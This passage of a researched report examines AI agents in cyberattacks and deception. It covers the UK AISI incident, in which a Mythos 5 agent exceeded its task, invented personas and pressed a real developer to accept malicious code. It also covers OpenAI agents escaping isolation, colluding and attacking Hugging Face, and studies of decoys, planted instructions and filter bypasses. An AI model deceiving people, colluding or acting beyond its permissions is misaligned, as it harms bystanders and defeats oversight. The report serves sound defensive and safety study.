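An AI company can search its own users' conversations, but it can't see what people do with a rival's model or one that runs on their own machines. Some attackers seem to understand this. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected Chinese group ran downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which hid its requests from the providers.

The attackers who get caught are often careless. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. The automated exploit system was discovered because somebody left a server exposed. The published cases can't show whether more careful groups use AI less, or use it just as much and leave fewer traces.

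Investigations of break-ins avoid part of this problem because they start from the victim, whichever model the attacker used. CyberInsider reports that Google's September findings drew on Mandiant's incident response as well as Google's own platforms. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025, roughly a year of full-time work for 250 people. Mandiant's clients are organizations that noticed a break-in and could pay for help, so they aren't typical either, but they are a much broader group than the users of one chatbot.

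Many of these investigators also sell security products. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google promoted its November findings alongside a defense product that uses Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in showing that they catch misuse. The FBI and CISA have no products to sell. These interests don't make the companies' findings false, but they are a reason to trust specific facts, such as what was on the server, more than the companies' characterizations of them.

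Even specific facts can be hard to establish from outside. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the six-hour credential theft to a group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE's article on the same Google report attributes it to an unnamed criminal and discusses TeamPCP separately.

The biggest gap is the lack of totals needed to judge how common AI use is among attackers. CISA doesn't define "numerous," and ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI names no victims and gives no number of incidents. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat group, told reporters that "we can assume" all attackers now use AI in some way. That may well be right, but it is an assumption, and it groups criminals who use AI to translate an email with those who run a team of AI agents.

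Markovic reports 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The count includes exploits that people wrote without AI, so it doesn't measure how much of the rise AI caused. Google also warns of a flood of AI-generated exploits that don't work, which makes any count of published exploits hard to interpret.

### Old methods at a new speed

The more skeptical reading is that little has changed. SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend argues that AI adds speed and scale to a contest that otherwise stays the same. CISA likewise says that agents use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency sees AI as making known techniques faster and more adaptable rather than creating new threats.

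Agents have not made existing defenses useless, but they can still increase the number of victims and leave defenders less time to respond. If an agent lets a criminal try the same known weaknesses at ten times as many organizations and succeeds as often, there will be ten times as many victims. An attack that takes three hours can begin after the security team goes home and finish before anyone comes back, which is why the FBI now recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, with people reviewing the decision afterwards.

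The intrusion record implies that an agent can look like an employee to a computer just by signing in with a stolen password, without a persona, a backstory or a week of friendly messages. Much of CISA's advice is therefore about protecting accounts with phishing-resistant sign-in, such as the passkeys described in the previous section, and tight limits on what each account can reach.

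## Can an agent start impersonating people without being told to?

At least one agent already has. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented people online and used them to press a real software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Criminals or state hackers used the agents in the previous section's attacks, whereas this agent's operators were safety testers, and the only target they had assigned was a simulated network.

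### How a simulated exercise reached real people

UK AISI tests agents' hacking skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise of 122 runs, with seven models and two ranges. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

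Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort, so the evidence of prolonged impersonation comes almost entirely from one run.

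For the test, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the models' misuse classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that some agents on the harder range mistakenly received the instructions for the easier one. Those instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), so an agent that obeyed them could not succeed. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried the forbidden route anyway. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents with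 correct instructions also targeted outsiders.

### Two invented users and a skeptical student

In the main case, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then mistakenly concluded that its target was connected to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It set out to get malicious code into the project, expecting this to give it control of the target. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the victim relies on.

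The agent researched the project's maintainers, opened an account under an invented name and submitted the code. It also emailed developers under false identities. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had no part in the test, publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent then edited its work to look harmless, said the malicious code had been left in by accident, and used a second invented account to vouch for the first. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it plans to post the endorsement a few minutes later "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated."

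SC Media reports that the student didn't realize the two users were software and began to doubt their own conclusion. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request without accepting the code.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the student was running its code, which shows why the isolation mattered.

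### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the targets as part of the exercise and sometimes didn't.

Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that this smaller model apparently refused at one point to continue, stating that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. But the refusal is weak evidence of whether the agent knew it was targeting real people, since a plan to deceive a simulated maintainer would look much the same.

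Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person on the real internet. They then let the agent continue in a simulation and, in separate runs, asked it about the maintainer.

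When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once it had about four of the additions. But when it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16. The questions and attacks came from separate runs, so the agent may not have considered the harm before attacking. Still, ignorance doesn't explain the attacks well, because information that was enough for the agent to answer correctly didn't change what it did.

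An explicit instruction worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though that is still a lot for such a clear instruction.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning," in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use such assistants have the same file. If the file is equally likely whether the maintainer is a human or an AI, it isn't evidence for either.

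All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and would more easily find fault with arguments to the contrary. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 made more clearly invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

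Anthropic's own replays support the same conclusion. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays that began midway through the attack or later. In a separate test that added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5 percent. Neither set of experiments shows whether the bad reasoning caused the attack or merely accompanied it.

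### An artifact of the test?

The skeptical reading is that the agents did what AISI asked them to do. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising," given open internet access and no filters. Deceiving people is an ordinary part of hacking, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid it. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behavior "to some degree."

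Marius Hobbhahn takes the other view. He runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their operators, and he told Scientific American that agents from several companies had taken unauthorized routes when these looked useful. The companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this but haven't managed to. AISI likewise describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult goal.

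If the test design alone explained the behavior, different models should act similarly under the same conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
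| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The model matters a lot. But the table doesn't show how often agents impersonated people, because an agent could try to deliver the code without first trying to influence a human reviewer. A zero also doesn't always indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

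The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have been more willing to attack than it would be on the real internet.

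The percentages also depend on the scenario. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in its simulations of a related incident. In AISI's scenarios, the same two models attempted delivery at most 1 percent of the time. None of these figures is a good forecast of how often an agent would deceive people in ordinary work. The test design explains how the agents could reach strangers, but not why Mythos 5 attacked them so much more often than other models did.

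### The companies' replies

OpenAI told Scientific American that AISI had run its tests under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use," which AISI also says. Anthropic first called for shared standards for building and securing test environments. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed this incident and three of the company's own to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

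Anthropic had also withdrawn its explanation of its own incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. In July the company said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

AISI planned an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. In October AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR, and no review of this incident had appeared by early December.

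METR has, however, investigated OpenAI's incident from the same month, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their enclosure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI deleted the board, the agents built another. (California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, a case that the section on the law takes up.)

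The Record notes that the main strategy in AISI's incident was to deceive people. OpenAI's agents did more damage and cooperated on a far larger scale, but they attacked computers.

### Without a persona or a malicious user

Designers wrote the personas for the decoys and scam agents in earlier sections. The Mythos 5 agent had general-purpose tools and a hacking task, and it made up identities when it needed them. A developer who wants an agent to pose as someone for a day or two may therefore not need a published design, which lowers the marginal risk of publishing one for such short deceptions. The case is weaker evidence about the month-long relationships that CHATTERBOX's designers had to engineer, because the whole attempt on the project took about a day and a half.

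The incident also suggests that the harm a deceptive agent does depends on more than its operator's intentions. SANDMAN and CHATTERBOX are defensible largely because their operators control whom they deceive. AISI's operators had good intentions too, but their agent chose its own victim. A decoy agent with broad tools and a demanding goal, such as finding out where a scammer banks, could in principle start deceiving bystanders too. Nobody has reported a decoy doing this, and having a human approve messages makes it less likely.

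AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but Anthropic describes a partial precedent. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to get the decision reversed. This was coercion rather than impersonation, but it put similar pressure on a similar volunteer.

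### Human review and AISI's changes

AISI says human judgment and ordinary security practice prevented the worst outcomes, in several cases narrowly. The student's approach worked because it didn't depend on identifying the users. One person or program can open several accounts, so an endorsement from an unknown account is weak evidence. The student could check the code itself, which does the same thing whoever vouches for it. However, not every project has a stranger who is willing to check a submission and dispute it.

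AISI did not detect the behavior until July 28, three days after it began, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American.

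UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the exercise and began scanning about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behavior. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, now that AISI had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. AISI's August plan included checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

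Monitoring can fail if it relies on what the agent writes about its plans. When Anthropic replayed its separate Mythos 5 incident, a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the attack because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

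## Can attacking agents avoid defenders, and do decoys still catch them?

A decoy can expose even an intruder who has signed in with an employee's stolen password. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI models fell for decoys more readily than people did, and the decoys usually alerted defenders before an agent did serious damage. It is less certain that decoys keep agents away from real targets. In one large test, a combination of traps stopped most models, but OpenAI's Astra still reached a real target in 8 of 10 runs.

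### How defenders notice an intruder

Security software recognizes known attacks by their signatures, such as a fragment of malicious code or a request that exploits a familiar flaw. Bridges and colleagues point out that signatures stop most previously seen attacks, which forces attackers to spend money on new ones. But signatures do little against stolen accounts, because signing in with a correct password isn't an attack pattern.

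Defenders therefore also look for unusual behavior, such as an accounts clerk who signs in at 3 a.m. and copies ten thousand files. But real employees often do odd things, and analysts can rarely tell why from a single log entry. Suppose a company has 10,000 sign-ins a day and its analysts can check the 50 strangest. If an intruder behaves normally enough to rank 500th, the analysts would have to check ten times as many to find it.

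Software that imitates people makes this worse. An attacker who gave an agent a plausible working day, as SANDMAN's designers did for their decoy, would push its activity further down the list. But this would also slow the attack, and the automated attacks in the FBI's alert were dangerous partly because they took only a few hours. An agent that typed at human speed and stopped for lunch would give defenders days to notice other signs of the attack.

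Decoys let defenders detect intruders without comparing their activity with normal behavior, since any contact with a decoy is suspicious. Decoys may also slow down intruders who never touch them, because an attacker who fears a decoy has a reason to check each machine first and to try well-known methods before risking a valuable secret one.

### What agents have done to hide

The reported cases mostly involve hiding what an agent is doing or where its requests come from. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, simple scans of the logs missed the traffic that controlled the intrusion, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. The Mythos 5 agent in the UK AISI incident edited its malicious code to look harmless. Some attackers have run models inside cloud systems they had broken into, out of sight of the AI companies. No agent in these cases copied an employee's habits to blend in.

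That may be because nobody has done it, or because nobody has caught it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) can't show which, because it covers only misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Other claims are predictions. Tracebit, which sells canaries, warns in *Deception vs Autonomous AI Attackers* that AI can sift large amounts of data to pick out old decoys that don't fit the network around them. This warning has some laboratory support. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, cites an experiment in which attacking agents skipped machines they suspected of being honeypots. Tracebit has also argued that its canaries would have caught the agents at Hugging Face, but this is untested because they weren't deployed there.

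### Recognizing a trap and taking it anyway

The largest comparison of AI models with human attackers comes from Horizon3, a security vendor with a commercial interest in persuading companies to update their defenses. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) showed 21 models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web-server logs. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines that looked like traps, producing 10,962 decisions, or three per model for each snapshot. The researchers compared the results with those of 47 human security testers from an earlier study.

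The models attacked the decoys 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the people. Even the most cautious model attacked them 61 percent of the time. The models also found 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, while the people found 44 percent. If these measures are comparable, the models attacked decoys and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, so they may have attacked anything that looked promising. The people were only slightly more selective.

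Prinos and colleagues report a "recognition–action gap." When a model's written reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model still fell for one 73.4 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of its reasoning and took 73 percent of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned traps in only 10 percent of its reasoning and took 68 percent of them. Across all the models, naming traps was not clearly related to avoiding them.

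Part of this gap may come from models taking reasonable risks. Claude Opus 4.7 saw a server advertising very old software, wrote that it was "possibly a honeypot banner," and marked it for attack because it might also be full of flaws. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. A wrong guess therefore didn't set off an alarm or end the attack, as it might in a real network.

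Other cases look like ordinary mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two decoy lines and then attacked a different trap that it took to be real. The 73 percent figure may mix such errors with cases where a model knowingly attacked a trap.

Prinos and colleagues also doubt that decoys draw AI attackers away from real weaknesses. When decoys were present, human testers targeted real weaknesses 22 percent less, while the models showed no significant change. The researchers attribute this to an AI attacker's ability to pursue the bait and the real weakness at the same time. That may be true of a team of agents, but the experiment didn't run any. Its models marked lines on a page, and marking one line didn't stop them from marking another, whereas an agent in a real network spends time and money on every false lead.

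### When a real weakness is also open

An agent may not need the bait if it finds a real way in first. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this with a mock records service that had a genuine flaw, a debugging page that exposed a working key. The decoys were elsewhere on the site. A small language model ignored all of them, took the key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same in a second session with a more elaborate decoy. Two sessions are only anecdotal evidence, but the behavior makes sense because an agent that already has a working key has no reason to look for another.

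Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the place where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with another small model.

| What the debugging page gave the agent | Sessions in which it stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing (page removed) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key that raised an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak prevented every theft, so adding a fake key as a decoy did not prevent any more. But the decoy identified the attacker in 19 sessions, which the repaired service had no way to do without it.

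The comparison is slightly biased against decoys, because the service had only one weakness and there were no thefts left to prevent once Ghifiardi had fixed it. Most real networks have flaws that their owners don't know about, so an early alarm from a decoy could stop an intruder from finding the next one. The result is still a good argument for removing real keys before planting fake ones.

An alarm can also trigger a fast response. In a single test on Google's cloud, the attacker began logging in to a decoy, and the system refused its next request within 303 milliseconds. Another client completed all 100 of its legitimate requests.

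In a simulation with several agents, the bait also caught one on the defenders' side. It already had the correct key, but it visited the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. A company's own AI assistants could set off alarms meant for intruders in the same way. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating bait use as strong but inconclusive evidence of an intrusion, and responding with a reversible measure, such as a 15-minute block.

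Both models were small by current standards, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some of their failures were unrelated to the defenses. In one simulation, the agents sent all 90 of their export requests to an address that didn't exist.

### Misleading the agent

Other researchers have tried to stop agents as well as detect them. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 ways to hide real systems from an agent, lure it to fake ones or keep it busy with useless work. Most rely on false information that the agent finds while exploring.

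The main test used 11 practice machines built for hacking competitions. An agent running GPT-4o attacked each one three times without the defenses and three times with them. With the defenses in place, it never got past the first stage of an attack, which the paper reports as a 100 percent success rate for the defenses. However, the agent also failed to break into four of the machines without the defenses, so its failures on those four aren't evidence that the defenses worked.

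Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defenses. When they gave the agent relevant excerpts from their own paper, the share of planted items that worked fell only from 84 to 78 percent. Stronger countermeasures by the attacker cut that share to between about 0 and 14 percent, but they also made the agent reject between 25 and 99 percent of harmless information, and an agent that rejects nearly all of it can't do much on a network.

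The best compromise for the attacker combined several detectors. Each planted item then worked only 14 percent of the time, but if the items act independently, at least one in ten would still work 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.86^10). The real figure could be lower, because an agent that recognized one fake might look harder at the next. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may combine caution with competence much better.

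A newer experiment, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't depend on the agent preferring the bait. A language model read a web application's code and planned decoys for it, while a separate program watched incoming requests. Once a visitor touched a decoy or clearly attacked a likely weak spot, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so a successful attack would break into the copy.

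Roh and colleagues tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against a DeepSeek model running in the open-source attack tool that criminals took over in the summer of 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins with no defense | Break-ins with decoys and rerouting | Attacks that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| Attack tool, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
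| Attack tool, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that the attack tool's attempts mostly still worked despite the defense, but they hit the wrong target. (Only 31 of the 40 defended runs in the second row were valid, though the recorded invalid runs contained no break-ins either.) The program typically identified the tool after five or six requests, in under half a minute. In one run it needed more than 31,000 requests, and the real application survived only because those requests all went to a page that didn't exist.

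Roh and colleagues didn't compare rerouting with blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the application just as well. Rerouting has the added benefit that the attacker may leave with false information. In 30 of 110 valid runs, the attack tool reported a planted fake secret as genuine, and in five of those reports it had correctly called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, so this benefit may shrink against better attackers.

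The program also has to keep recognizing the same attacker, which was easy in the experiment because each attacker had its own connection. On a busy public website, it could lose track of an attacker or send a real customer to the copy. A simple program that followed links like an ordinary visitor never reached the copy, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything.

These results fit Ghifiardi's conclusion that bait works best where the attacker has to pass. Roh and colleagues describe a rival system, AgentTrap, that puts decoys beside a weakness and leaves the weakness reachable. It reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. AgentSnare also leaves the real weakness reachable but builds its decoys during the attack, and its designers reported no real break-ins on 15 tasks. A well-made decoy can therefore apparently work even when the attacker can still reach the real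 weakness.

### Can an agent tell that a server is fake?

Most of the bait in the experiments above was fixed, such as false keys and files. A honeypot run by a language model has to improvise, which gives it more chances to contradict itself. *Honeyval*, developed by Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google, measures how well such honeypots hold up against hacking agents.

The researchers had inexpensive language models imitate 16 small web applications, based on the applications' specifications. Agents then attacked each imitation with a specific goal, such as deleting a database table. The researchers told the agents that the target might be a honeypot and that they could leave if they thought it was.

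Two control tests make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the same agents attacked real versions of the applications, which shows whether they are competent attackers and how often they mistake a real application for a fake. An agent that called everything a honeypot would identify every fake but also abandon every real target. In the second, the fakes had to answer ordinary requests correctly, because even a honeypot that fools hackers would soon look suspicious if it failed at these.

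Even with the warning, the agents recognized the model-run honeypots only 24 percent of the time on average. They were still competent attackers. With the same warning, Anthropic's Claude Code broke into 98.8 percent of the vulnerable real applications. Google's Gemini CLI recognized more of the fakes than the other agents, but it wrongly flagged real applications at a similar rate.

The agents usually recognized simpler honeypots with prepared replies, and sent them an average of 30.7 requests per attack, compared with 78.5 for the model-run honeypots. More requests give defenders more to study. In most pairings, the attacker's model also cost more to run than the honeypot's.

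Improving one feature often made another worse. A faster model with stored replies cut the response time from 2.5 seconds to 0.2, but Gemini CLI then recognized the honeypot 79 percent of the time, up from 38 percent. Prompting the honeypot to persuade attackers that the application was secure kept them busy for longer, but it nearly doubled the average recognition rate, to 45 percent. The researchers also adapted an existing honeypot framework, Trapster, for the test, and Gemini CLI recognized its AI version 99 percent of the time.

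The researchers also put instructions in the honeypots' replies, hoping the attacking agent would obey them. The instructions often failed, and recognition rose to 50 percent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues likewise found that hidden instructions generally made their defenses less effective, and *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist them. Plain false information will probably remain useful for longer, because an agent can't explore an unfamiliar network without believing some of what it finds.

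### Will agents learn to avoid the bait?

Tracebit, whose business depends on decoys doing well, has run the largest tests with complete agents, using a realistic copy of a company's cloud system. In *Webinar*, Brucato (June 2026) reported 951 runs with ten models. The agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator control. In 95.9 percent of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy called a canary raised the alarm beforehand, by a median of eight minutes.

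Eight minutes is plenty of time for a program to cut off access automatically, but not much for an analyst to read the alert, decide whether it is genuine and find the right account. The canaries didn't stop the agents by themselves. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), published in October, covers 773 runs. Ordinary canaries were in place in the 71 baseline runs, and the agents still reached at least one real target in 70 of them.

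Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap designed to waste the agents' time or mislead them. With all nine in place, the agents reached a target in 13 of 70 runs. Eight of those successes came from Astra's 10 runs, and the other five came from 60 runs by the other six models.

The traps slowed Astra down, from 9 minutes to 81, and it reached fewer than half as many targets per run. But Tracebit concedes that more capable models are already harder to deceive, and it expects descriptions of its traps to end up in the training data for new ones. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 19 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 88 percent (1 − 0.81^10). Decoys are more useful as alarms when attackers keep trying, because each attempt is another chance to catch them.

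One trap in the October test was a fake security report that labeled the real targets as canaries. Used alone, it cut successful runs for four of the models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early. Expecting decoys can therefore hurt an attacker, because an agent that avoids suspected traps may also avoid real targets. In an earlier Tracebit study, just telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Defenders can't put that warning in an attacker's instructions, but they can put it in a convincing document for the agent to find.

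Tracebit's result conflicts with Horizon3's finding that models suspect traps and attack anyway. The most likely reason is that Tracebit's agents were attacking and could choose another route or give up, while Horizon3's models were answering a question. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues agree that the conflict needs more research.

Some defenses will probably become less effective over time. In July, Tracebit planted text in a canary to trigger the attacking model's safety training. Tracebit reported that the share of runs completing any attack fell from 91 to 15 percent. This approach depends on the attacker using a model that refuses dangerous requests, and criminals can choose one that doesn't.

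Defenders can also change their decoys. In *Towards Agentic Honeynet Configuration*, Mirra, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had a language model read security alerts, guess what an attacker wanted and choose which honeypot to show next. The model could often follow the attack, but only in a simulation with scripted attackers. Changing decoys costs little compared with training a new model, so defenders should be able to keep up for a while if they replace decoys before attackers learn to recognize them.

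Decoys will probably remain useful for detecting attacking agents longer than for misdirecting them. One correct guess may be enough for an agent to find a real target among the fakes, but it has to judge every item it touches correctly to avoid setting off an alarm.

The bait in these experiments was a key, a file or a server, not an invented employee like SANDMAN's clerk. An agent can judge such objects largely by how they look and respond, but a persona also has a history it can check. A human intruder in a hurry may not compare the clerk's calendar with months of email and network records, but an AI agent could do much of that in minutes. Decoy employees may therefore lose their advantage sooner than fake passwords do.

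## What do AI companies do to stop this use of their models?

AI companies can act before an attacker reaches a defender's network, because they receive every request made to their models through an app or online service. The big companies forbid scams and bots that pose as people, train their models to refuse harmful requests, filter conversations and ban accounts. They also give vetted security professionals more freedom. These measures work best when a request looks dangerous, but a scam agent's messages mostly look friendly. In one test, none of three popular filters correctly identified any romance scams.

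### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans scams, phishing and social engineering. It also bans fake personas that convince people they are "interacting with a human when they are not," except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. Businesses that build public chatbots on Claude must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may send a warning, limit the customer's access or close the account.

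The persona rule, read literally, also covers decoys. A system like CHATTERBOX works only while scammers believe they are talking to a person. The policy's exception for security research is in the section on breaking into computer systems, and the persona rules have no equivalent. It is less clear whether the rule covers SANDMAN's clerk, since an intruder who watches the clerk work isn't exactly interacting with it. Anthropic can also agree on different terms with some government customers, so a public agency might get permission that a university lab wouldn't.

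Anthropic wouldn't necessarily shut down a research decoy, but a careful research team would have to ask first, which a scammer wouldn't do. The company also has to learn of a violation some other way before a written rule gives it grounds to act.

### Does the model refuse, or admit to being an AI?

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes test this in agents. The institutes gave two agents simulated tools and a set of fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. When the user's request was malicious, an agent passed only if it refused outright, and doing part of the task counted as a failure.

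The requests in these tests are openly harmful, such as a request to find a fake passport. But a model has no reason to refuse when asked to write a warm reply to someone's good-morning message.

A model also has to rely on what users say about themselves. Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence team, studied attackers' real prompts and found that models often complied when the user simply claimed to have permission, according to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew it was hard to see how to support legitimate security testers while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

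A model that doesn't recognize a scam could still protect the target by telling the truth when asked whether it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the human persona from their WhatsApp experiment, then asked each model five questions an ordinary person might ask, including "Are you an AI?" and an appeal to ethics. They asked each question 20 times per model, in separate sessions, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

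A model that never admitted to being an AI in 100 answers probably has a true admission rate below about 3 percent under these conditions. But the test used only one set of instructions, which told the models to pass for human, so it shows that a developer could turn disclosure off but not that models deny being AIs on their own.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in August 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models, so it is hard to check Anthropic's statement to WIRED that the results don't reflect its current safeguards.

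Companies could train models to answer truthfully when asked whether they are an AI, whatever the developer's instructions. (Some laws require disclosure, which the section on the law covers.) The rule would expose decoys, because scammers ask them the same question. Criminals could also switch to a model without the rule. It still looks worthwhile, because people who ask are already suspicious and a truthful answer would reach them before they had sent any money. Companies could make an exception for decoy operators whose identity and purpose they have checked.

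Gressel and colleagues also suggest that people test a suspicious contact with tasks that humans do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. People can do this without the AI company's help, but any list of such puzzles will go out of date as models improve.

### Filters that judge one message at a time

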